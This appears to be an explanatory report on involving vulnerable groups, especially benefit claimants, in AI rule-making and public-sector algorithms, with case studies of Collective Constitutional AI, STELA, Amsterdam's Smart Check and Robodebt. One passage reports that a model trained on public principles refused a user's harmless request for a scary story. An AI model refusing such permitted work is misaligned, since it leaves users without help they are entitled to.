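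Models can exaggerate differences between groups as well as hide differences within them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions that groups answer alike, since a model that produces a disagreement there is stereotyping. In the town, the office could ask whether letters should state the payment date, which presumably everyone wants. If the chatbot gave a different answer when it was asked to answer for claimants, the office should doubt its other answers about them.

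Dividing people into smaller groups captures more of these differences but leaves less data for each group. Eight yes-or-no attributes make 256 combinations, and the town has only 20 claimants. If one of them is disabled and speaks little English, neither the average claimant nor the average disabled person would represent her well. Wu and Bodhwani suggest partial pooling, in which estimates for a small group also use data from larger ones. That makes the estimates more stable but pulls hers back towards the averages that represent her poorly.

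Small groups also have less privacy. A reward model for disabled claimants with little English would in effect record one woman's opinions. Fleisig and colleagues found that a short survey about people's online habits and experiences predicted their ratings as well as demographic facts did, so developers may not need to ask about race or sexuality. Using both worked best, however, and the survey asked whether people had been targets of toxic content, which some would rather not disclose. Sometimes the chatbot needs only the subject of a question. Anyone asking about a refused claim is probably a claimant or helping one, so the chatbot could explain appeals without knowing who is asking.

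### One rule for everyone

A chatbot can give different people different replies, but some decisions have to be the same for everybody. If each forum user could choose a personal jury, the gay colleague would no longer see the message about children, but everyone else would still read it. The benefits office can't set one appeal deadline for people who want speed and another for people who want time.

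In such cases, keeping judgments apart shows that groups disagree but doesn't settle what to do. In the earlier example, where claimants averaged 47, non-claimants 52.9 and the cut-off was 50, weighting by population led the office to buy the program. If the two groups count equally, the average is 49.95 and the office keeps its public servants. Wu and Bodhwani note that different goals call for different weights, and that equal weights depend on how someone defines the groups. If the office split non-claimants into taxpayers and pensioners with the same average, weighting the three groups equally would give 50.9, and the office would buy the program even though nobody had changed their mind.

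## Can vulnerable people help write the rules a system follows?

So far, claimants have rated replies or answered surveys, and someone else has decided how to use their answers. The town office could instead ask them to help write the rules for its program and its chatbot. How much a vulnerable group gains depends on who takes part, what they produce and who makes the final decision.

Three projects took different approaches. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew up rules for chatbots from discussions with historically marginalised Americans. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the wider American public for rules and trained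 a language model on them, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

| Project | Who took part | What they produced | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | 23 donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff | A model of each person's priorities, which votes for them | The charity's staff |
| STELA | 44 people from four marginalised groups | Comments that became 38 rules | The researchers |
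| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Statements and votes that became 75 principles | The organisers |

### Who takes part

At the charity 412 Food Rescue, staff chose where each donation went, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share food more fairly, but sending more of it to poorer areas can mean longer drives for volunteers. Lee and colleagues therefore asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff how to balance fairness against driving time.

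Lee and colleagues did not ask the people who eat the food. They explain that these people generally know nothing about how the service works, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Pantry employees acted as proxies for their clients instead. But someone who relies on a pantry doesn't need to understand dispatching to know which days she can collect food and whether she has a stove to cook it on. Lee and colleagues say they will look for a way to include clients. They also plan to recruit more people from minorities, since all but one of their participants were white.

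Bergman and colleagues recruited members of the groups themselves: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and 9 Latina/o/x people. The project therefore defined vulnerability by group rather than by situation. The researchers deliberately chose people with varied incomes, ages and home areas, but everyone had to speak fluent English and join a video call.

Huang, Liao and colleagues matched their sample to the American population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company didn't track. They also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had drawn many nonsense answers. The filter probably improved the statements, but it excluded people whose first encounter with a chatbot might be on a benefits office's website. And as in the town's survey, most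 people in a representative sample don't claim benefits.

### From opinions to rules

In WeBuildAI, each participant chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since their last donation and other features. A program modeled each person's priorities from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare how the two models worked and keep the one that described them better. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

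Participants also said how much each stakeholder group's votes should count, and these weights can change the result. Suppose a dispatcher's model ranks three pantries in the order P, Q, R, and a recipient's model ranks them Q, R, P. First place earns two points and second place one, so Q wins with three points to P's two. If the dispatcher's vote counts three times as much, P wins with six points to Q's five. On average, participants gave the charity's own staff the most weight and recipient organisations the second most. People who depend on an organisation may defer to it because it knows the work or because they are used to it deciding.

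STELA began with examples of what a chatbot might say:

1. Experts on hateful speech listed themes that concerned each group, such as hints that Latina/o/x people are in the country illegally.
2. One language model provoked another into conversations on these themes, and the researchers picked six to ten ambiguous ones for each session.
3. Participants rated each conversation, discussed it for a while in groups of four to six, and rated it again.
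4. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When someone said that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that a chatbot should not be rude or judgemental.
5. Outside experts checked whether the rules were faithful to what people had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot says he probably qualifies, then says his five years of work make him ineligible. Participants objected that it had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage him from studying. Similarly, someone whose claim was refused could lose money if a chatbot wrongly told her she had no case for an appeal.

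Bergman and colleagues compared their 38 rules with those that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that fell under five of their ten headings. Some rules count under more than one heading.

| Heading | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Impartiality | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
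| Helpfulness | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Humility | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Respect for rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Although the researchers had chosen conversations about insults and stereotypes, participants often talked about getting balanced, useful answers with sources. This is the most interesting result, because the material should have pushed them towards discussing harm. The gap in impartiality is less impressive than it looks. Bergman and colleagues counted a rule against racial or religious prejudice as impartiality, but counted none of Claude's rules that way, even though one forbids racist, sexist and discriminatory replies. Some of the difference must come from how they sorted similar rules. The absence of rules about rights may only mean that the researchers showed participants no conversations about privacy.

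Developers' own choices might just as easily have been different. *Desired behaviors*, a review of ethics in machine learning, quotes Anthropic researchers who said in 2021 that they had picked "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria partly because the words were "simple and memorable". Other companies then adopted the criteria with small changes.

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a list of principles couldn't achieve, such as making the AI report crimes. They then selected the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

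About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution also appear in the one Anthropic was using. The public's list has a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacks. Anthropic's list borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and includes an adequate standard of living and health care, which the public's doesn't, so it is better for claimants on that point. But it also has a rule that the model should avoid giving specific legal advice and suggest a lawyer, which is little use to someone who can't pay for one. The public's list has no such rule.

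### Group-aware consensus

To choose statements, Huang, Liao and colleagues used a score called group-aware consensus, which is high only if every opinion group tends to agree. It multiplies the groups' levels of support:

score = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

Suppose the town's claimants and non-claimants form two opinion groups and vote on three rules for the chatbot.

| Rule | Non-claimants (80) | Claimants (20) | Overall support | Score |
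|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep answers short, even if that leaves out appeals | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| Use a formal tone | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |
| Always explain how to appeal | 60% | 100% | 68% | 0.60 |

A simple vote would rank the first rule highest, but group-aware consensus ranks it last because claimants reject it, and the score doesn't depend on their share of the town.

None of the three would have entered the public constitution. The organisers set the cut-off score at 0.723 because they wanted about as many distinct ideas as the 95 in Anthropic's list. With two groups, a statement that one group supports unanimously still needs 72.3% support from the other. Claimants can therefore block a harmful rule, but non-claimants can also block a rule that claimants need. If the chatbot mentions appeals only when a rule tells it to, claimants also need a way to get that rule adopted.

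The principle about disability is in the public constitution because most people support it. One of the organisers' starting statements, "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", is not among the 75 principles. The constitution also omits a statement that put the common good above individual rights and its opposite, because the two opinion groups disagreed about them. Principles that meet such a high cut-off can be bland, such as the one telling the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities".

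The groups are also clusters of opinion, which the program finds by placing people who vote alike close together on a map. In this sample, Polis found two groups, one with roughly two-thirds of the participants and the other with one-third. The grouping doesn't take account of anyone's income, disability or benefit status. Suppose the town's adults divide mainly over whether a chatbot should make jokes, and claimants are spread evenly across both camps. Support for the rule about short answers is then 78% in each camp, and its score rises from 0.095 to 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, which is still below the actual cut-off. But if only 10 of the 100 adults were claimants, support would be 86.5% in each camp and the score 0.75, and the rule would pass even though nine in ten claimants opposed it.

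A rule's score also depends on the number of clusters. If non-claimants formed two clusters instead of one, each with 65% support for a formal tone, that rule's score would fall from 0.39 to 0.25 without anyone changing their vote.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose will govern the model. This is a fair description of what happens to a small group whose members are scattered across the clusters, but a minority that forms its own cluster has something close to a veto. Huang, Liao and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, citing privacy and a wish not to claim that anyone's vote spoke for a whole group. They accept that a breakdown might help to ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented. Without one, nobody can tell whether poorer participants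 wanted something that the final list omits.

### Discussion instead of voting

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on one another's statements but never talked to each other, and the organisers think discussion could have produced more considered views. The best-known experiment on using a language model to help people deliberate is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, mostly in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one with the widest predicted support. Members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

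Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Support for the majority's position grew, but the system also included dissenters' criticisms in the revised statements. In the town, a revised statement might favour the faster program on the condition that every refused applicant gets a hearing within two weeks. That would be a real gain for claimants, although the office would still buy a program they didn't want.

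The dissenters in the study were the people who held the less common opinion in their group, and they had no particular stake in the question. Claimants also have to take part in the discussion. If the town formed groups of five at random, about a third would contain no claimant. A group made up only of claimants, as in STELA, avoids this, but then nobody from the other side hears them. A discussion also lets everyone argue for the position they already hold, unlike experiments in which people choose principles without knowing their own position.

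### Do the rules change the system?

Huang, Liao and colleagues trained two models in the same way, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks information, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The organisers suggest that the accessibility principle may be the reason, but it can't be the only one, since the public's model was also less biased in categories unrelated to disability.

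The public's model was also two to three percentage points worse at reproducing Americans' political opinions, across the spectrum. It declined to give an opinion more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. A model can therefore follow rules that people chose and still reflect their opinions less accurately. Some popular rules also had side effects. The public wanted the "least scary" responses, and the model refused a user's request for a scary story.

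The organisers had no direct way to measure whether the model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier research had not investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. In its tests, models followed prohibitions better than instructions to do something desirable. Over half of the public's principles are of the second type, as is a rule that tells a chatbot to explain appeals.

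The evidence from the other two projects is thinner. Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on their rules, and they say it is still unknown whether rules from communities reduce harm more than developers' rules do. Lee and colleagues tested their algorithm on past donations, and it distributed them more fairly than the dispatchers had, without sending food further. But this test can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

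Claimants could also help write the test. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a method in which community members contribute to the data and criteria for evaluating health chatbots. A claimant who missed a deadline because a letter was unclear knows a question the office should ask its chatbot. If the chatbot answers wrongly, the office can see the failure without guessing how the model interprets a principle.

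### Who has the last word

None of these projects gave participants final control. In WeBuildAI, the algorithm ranks the possible recipients and shows each stakeholder group's average ranking, and a dispatcher then decides. Showing these averages at least makes it visible when staff overrule the recipients.

After experts had checked STELA's rules for accuracy, others reviewed them against human rights, legal standards and good safety practice, and found some conflicts. Bergman and colleagues left the published rules as they were, but they argue that experts may sometimes need to correct a community's rules, because people "do not always hold the most ethical or desirable preferences". This is hard to deny, since a marginalised group can be prejudiced against another. But the argument needs limits, or the people in charge could use it to dismiss any rule they find inconvenient. An office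 could reasonably reject a rule from claimants that insulted immigrants, but it couldn't use the same argument to reject one that made the chatbot slower.

Developers have used public input selectively. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said its public-input work had led it to add a principle about accessibility for disabled people. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

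OpenAI reported a similar exercise in *Collective alignment* (August 2025). It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses, then compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and put off or rejected other changes. Publishing the outcome lets outsiders see how the company used the input, which most consultations don't do. But the company picked the questions and decided which disagreements counted. A sample of that size spread across many countries also contains few people from any one vulnerable group.

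Public bodies can promise more, because they can change the law. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, describes how the government responded to AI-generated scam advertisements. It sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, and a representative group of 447 people discussed the problem in groups of ten. Tang says that parliament unanimously backed new laws within months and that the advertisements had disappeared by 2025. But Tang championed the method as an official, and the account doesn't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the laws. Participants were also settling a national policy that nearly everyone agreed on, whereas claimants would be asking for something that takes other people's time or money, as benefit recipients were when Amsterdam consulted them about a fraud-detection program.

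An article in Tech Policy Press argues that participation works only if the public's input could change a specific model, standard or deployment. The town office is well placed to meet that condition. Before the first meeting, it could promise claimants that it will adopt any legal rule about the chatbot that two-thirds of them support, and that it will explain every refusal in writing.

### What taking part costs

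Participation takes time, and researchers don't always pay well for it. STELA's participants received $150 for a survey and a 90-minute discussion. Those in WeBuildAI received $10 an hour for up to five sessions and a workshop over a year, and eight of the 23 dropped out early because their schedules or jobs changed. People with insecure work or no childcare will find it hardest to stay. Claimants also risk having a benefits agency count the fee as income.

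The heaviest burden may fall on unpaid people. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. One of them, Katie, labelled images for small fees and began to ask what the labels were for when she was given photographs of border crossings. She became a campaigner for data workers' rights and said that the work "does take a lot of time and energy". Fiona, a content moderator, had agreed to a job that the company called slightly challenging, but it turned out to involve gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

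From such accounts, Ajmani and colleagues build a ladder of meaningful participation. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a free choice to agree or refuse, and finally agency, the ability to shape the outcome. They argue that each rung depends on the ones below it. Sabrina, who moderates an online community without pay, knew that AI companies were using its posts, but she could refuse only by leaving. Claimants are in a worse position, because even one who reads every leaflet about the new program can't refuse it without giving up the money. Her consent would be meaningful only if the office offered a human decision as an alternative.

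The interviewees came partly from activists' mailing lists and researchers' online groups, so they were probably more critical than most people who work with AI. Their complaints nevertheless fit what other researchers criticise as participation-washing, in which an organisation consults people to look responsible and then does what it had already planned. An activist in the study said participation often gets confused with real ownership or control.

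Organisers can reduce the burden on participants, though sometimes this gives participants less say. Bergman and colleagues kept their sessions short, put warnings on upsetting material and left out the most toxic conversations. These precautions meant that the researchers chose what participants discussed, and they acknowledge that their process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory. *CALMA* (2025) describes a process that leaves more to participants, who work out through dialogue which qualities a model's responses should have. So far the process has had only a small trial with two populations, and the paper warns that such a process can reinforce dominant views or exclude marginalised voices.

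### Too many communities to ask

STELA had nine Latina/o/x participants, from a population of more than 60 million Americans. Bergman and colleagues reply that they wanted detailed reasons rather than a statistical estimate, and that some rules came up in all four groups, such as the demand for accurate facts with sources. This is a good defence of the shared rules but a weaker one for rules that came from one group, because nine other people might have raised different concerns.

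The problem is much larger for a general-purpose model. Holding two discussions with each of 100 communities in each of 50 countries would take 10,000 sessions, and the developer would have to repeat them as the model and its uses changed. Bergman and colleagues leave open how many groups would be enough and what to do when the groups' rules conflict. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) reports a similar, older complaint that design methods become too large to manage when they count everyone indirectly affected as a stakeholder.

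Meg Young, a researcher on technology governance, argues that developers should begin with the people most affected, because they know which problems need solving. *Envisioning Communities* (2021) similarly argues that the communities a system will affect should judge whether it does any good, since the usual reasoning puts the majority's needs first. Focusing on the people most affected shortens the list of people to consult, but somebody still has to decide who they are.

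The other answer is to consult people about particular uses of a model rather than the model itself. Tang proposes assistants that communities adapt to their own circumstances. A company that sells a model to thousands of customers can't meet every benefit claimant, but the town office can meet all twenty of its own and add their rules to its chatbot's instructions. However, if the model learned during training to give curt answers to people with poor English, an added instruction may not undo that.

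Participation can also fail when people are asked too narrow a question. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* examines algorithms that assign pupils to schools, and argues that collecting individual preferences may hold back social justice because people can only choose among the options a system gives them. A parent can rank five schools but can't use the ranking to say that all five need more money. Similarly, the town's claimants might come to a meeting about the chatbot's rules and say they want two more caseworkers. The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI would have had to remove that statement, because no principle for a language model could satisfy it.

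## What say do affected people have when public agencies deploy AI?

In March 2022, a council representing benefit claimants in Amsterdam asked the city to abandon an algorithm it was building to select benefit applications for investigation. The city instead changed the algorithm and tried it on real applicants in 2023, but abandoned it that November. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave its code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

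### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the payment may be delayed. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an *MIT Technology Review* investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

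City staff began designing the Smart Check algorithm in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first check. They wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real errors. They projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of debt as the main aim, since claimants must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to.

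The city had reason to be careful. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts that the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and wrongly ordered parents to repay childcare benefits between 2013 and 2019. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the European right to private life. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about how public systems behave once agencies deploy them.

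Smart Check used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to the score, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

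### What the claimants' council objected to

The Participation Council had up to 15 members. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city ordinance that governed it, reserved at least a third of the seats for individual claimants and the rest for organisations that represented them. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three objections:

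- treating age and similar characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory
- the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities
- it was applying algorithms to citizens' data without transparency or democratic control

The council put fraud at around 3% of applications. At that rate, even a flawless algorithm would have processed the personal data of 97 honest applicants for every three frauds it found.

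Staff removed age and some other variables and handled personal data more carefully, but continued with the project. The ordinance allowed this because it required the city's executive only to consider the council's advice. The council took no further part in the project.

### Choosing what counted as fair

In May 2022, Amsterdam staff tested the first version of the city's welfare fraud algorithm on recent applications. Human experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. A flag counted as wrong if the experts saw no need to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the results for people with and without Dutch nationality.

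| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the algorithm flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The algorithm looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because about 47% of applications from Dutch applicants were labelled as needing investigation, compared with about 60% of those from non-Dutch applicants. That difference is uncertain because, as the city admitted, the labels depended on subjective judgement.

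City staff wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the algorithm wrongly flagged. The choice was defensible, but it also specified which values the algorithm would follow, and the claimants' council had left before staff made it.

To correct the bias, staff changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where investigators had found a problem counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Cases where they had found nothing were weighted the opposite way. On the test data, the algorithm had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and after the correction the two groups were nearly equal. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the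 city hadn't checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equalising results by nationality could still leave migrant women, for example, worse off.

### What happened in the pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The algorithm flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The first version had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. The city's caseworkers, however, had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

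A higher threshold would have reduced the excess of flags, so that problem was easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it could be chance. If the algorithm wrongly flagged 10% of 1,600 applicants, half of them women, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 88 women and 72 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The city's account is more favorable. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the algorithm seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's findings are more detailed and come from tests the city ran, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Any comparison with caseworkers is weak. *MIT Technology Review* says a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, while Lighthouse says the algorithm had replaced the caseworkers' check,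 which left nothing to compare it with.

The sources also disagree about dates. The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to the city's website, from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, an official Algorithm Register listing, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the project. The council agreed on 17 April, evidently in 2024. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the project in autumn 2024, while the Max Planck Institute for Human Development dates the suspension to 2025. Both dates are too late, since Lighthouse's own technical account gives November 2023.

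Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot with a biased algorithm. The city says on its website that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the development phase. That is fair with regard to the removed variables, but the project continued for 20 months after the council asked the city to stop, and ended only when the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

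### Did claimants reject the values or the system?

Better value specification could have met only part of the council's objection. Removing age addressed the complaint about discriminatory variables, but no choice of variables or fairness measure could address the complaints that the city was screening everyone to find a few and had started without democratic approval. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said "we distrusted it from the start". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it.

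The council might not have opposed every algorithm. Van der Vliet said that members wanted to know whether Smart Check would benefit them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but hadn't applied. Amsterdam now has a program that works in applicants' favour. Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* describes a system, in use since July 2025, that identifies which low-income residents' requests for tax relief qualify and leaves the final decision to an employee. Another Amsterdam program, for self-employed people, grants about 5% of benefit applications without any employee's involvement, according to the Algorithm Register. An error by either program is less likely to cost an honest applicant money than a wrongful investigation is. Claimants may still not approve of these programs, and a council of 15 couldn't speak for all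 of the city's roughly 35,000 claimants.

Ending the pilot also returned the work to the caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory. She and other advocates had wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of claimants, none of which depended on whether Smart Check went ahead.

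### Robodebt

Australia's government didn't meaningfully consult claimants before it launched Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019. Robodebt was a simple automated calculation that involved no machine learning. It divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She correctly reported no earnings while she was claiming. The calculation spread her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The agency could then demand repayment unless she proved otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old. People who had lived on casual work could have explained this flaw to officials.

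The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law, and that officials gave little thought to the effect on claimants. Claimants could appeal, and some won. But the government neither challenged those tribunal decisions in a higher court nor applied them to everyone else, so the scheme continued. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a test case that claimant Deanna Amato brought in the Federal Court. Justice Bernard Murphy later said the scheme had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people.

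The government made people disprove debts that it had no legal basis for claiming. That failure was more basic than any inaccuracy in the estimates, which a more sophisticated algorithm might have reduced. The Commission recommended a reference group where claimants could tell the government about their experience. It also called for plain explanations of automated decisions, a clear way to seek review, and publication of the underlying rules so that experts could check them.

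### Consultation, veto, appeal and a human decision

Claimants in Amsterdam had a say before the city's system started but could not stop it, while claimants in Australia could only challenge the results of the system used there. Officials sometimes offer people one kind of say as if it could replace another.

| Kind of say | Who uses it | When | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A group or its representatives | Before or during design | Anything, if the agency agrees |
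| Veto | A group or its representatives | Before launch | Whether the system goes ahead |
| Appeal | One person | After a decision | That person's result |
| Right to a human decision | One person | During or after a decision | Who decides that person's case |

Amsterdam's ordinance barred the Participation Council from advising on individual cases, because claimants could already complain, object or appeal. This division is sensible, but it left nobody outside the city's government with the power to stop a harmful system. The elected city council had that power, but staff told its members about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month they planned to start the pilot.

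A right to a human decision wouldn't have helped much either. Under Smart Check, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided the claim. But an investigation can do harm even if the claimant wins. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, published a report on Denmark's fraud-detection algorithms in which one person compares being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun".

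Appeals work better when people can find out how a system works. In Arkansas, a lawsuit described in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* revealed that an algorithm gave disabled people too few hours of care and failed to account for particular conditions. The state replaced it in 2019. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues 30 disputes over government benefits. Challengers had full access to the evidence and achieved their aim in the disputes over Robodebt, SyRI and Dutch childcare benefits, while a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without any access. But challengers in California got a fraud system's mass lockouts reversed without access, and the strength of a case may explain both the access and the outcome. Being able to appeal seems to reassure few people by itself, since it made no significant difference to preferences in the British claimant study.

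In January 2024, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) says an evaluation had found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. Claimants therefore had no formal council when the city council voted on the project that April. A successor, which can also only advise, followed in January 2025. Its rules exclude former members, including van der Vliet.

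### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Smart Check would probably have qualified, although the city could have argued that choosing whom to investigate differs from assessing eligibility. Robodebt, which harmed hundreds of thousands of claimants using ordinary arithmetic, probably would not have qualified, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

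Developers of high-risk AI must consider whether their systems are likely to harm children and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Before first using such a system, a public authority must assess its effect on fundamental rights, including who is likely to be affected, the risks to them, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. The authority must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and they can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that significantly affects them.

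None of this requires an authority to consult claimants. The preamble says only that public bodies "could" involve representatives of affected groups in the assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, goes slightly further by requiring organisations that assess a risky use of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". It also restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, whether or not they involve AI. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so the lender can't avoid the restriction by having an employee merely confirm the score.

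The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an article in The National Law Review. The 2024 Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

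Dutch welfare law requires municipalities to consult claimants on policy, whether or not a proposal involves AI. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), which set up the new council, summarises the duty in Article 47 of the national Participation Act. Every municipality must let claimants or their representatives advise early on policy proposals and put items on the agenda, and must give them the support and information they need. But claimants have no veto, and the duty was already in force when Amsterdam overrode their advice on Smart Check.

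### The United States and the United Kingdom

In March 2024, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to consult affected communities about AI that could affect people's rights. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI, which includes AI for deciding on benefits, must test it, assess its impact and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. They should also seek feedback from "end users and the public", but the memorandum does not single out affected communities, and an end user may be the caseworker who operates the system. The guidance binds only federal agencies, but states run Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance. Claimants in those programmes depend more on the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must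 offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare benefits.

The UK has moved towards automating decisions and correcting errors afterwards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make significant decisions by automated means alone in more circumstances than before, though it keeps tighter limits for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act gives groups of claimants no role in approving a system.

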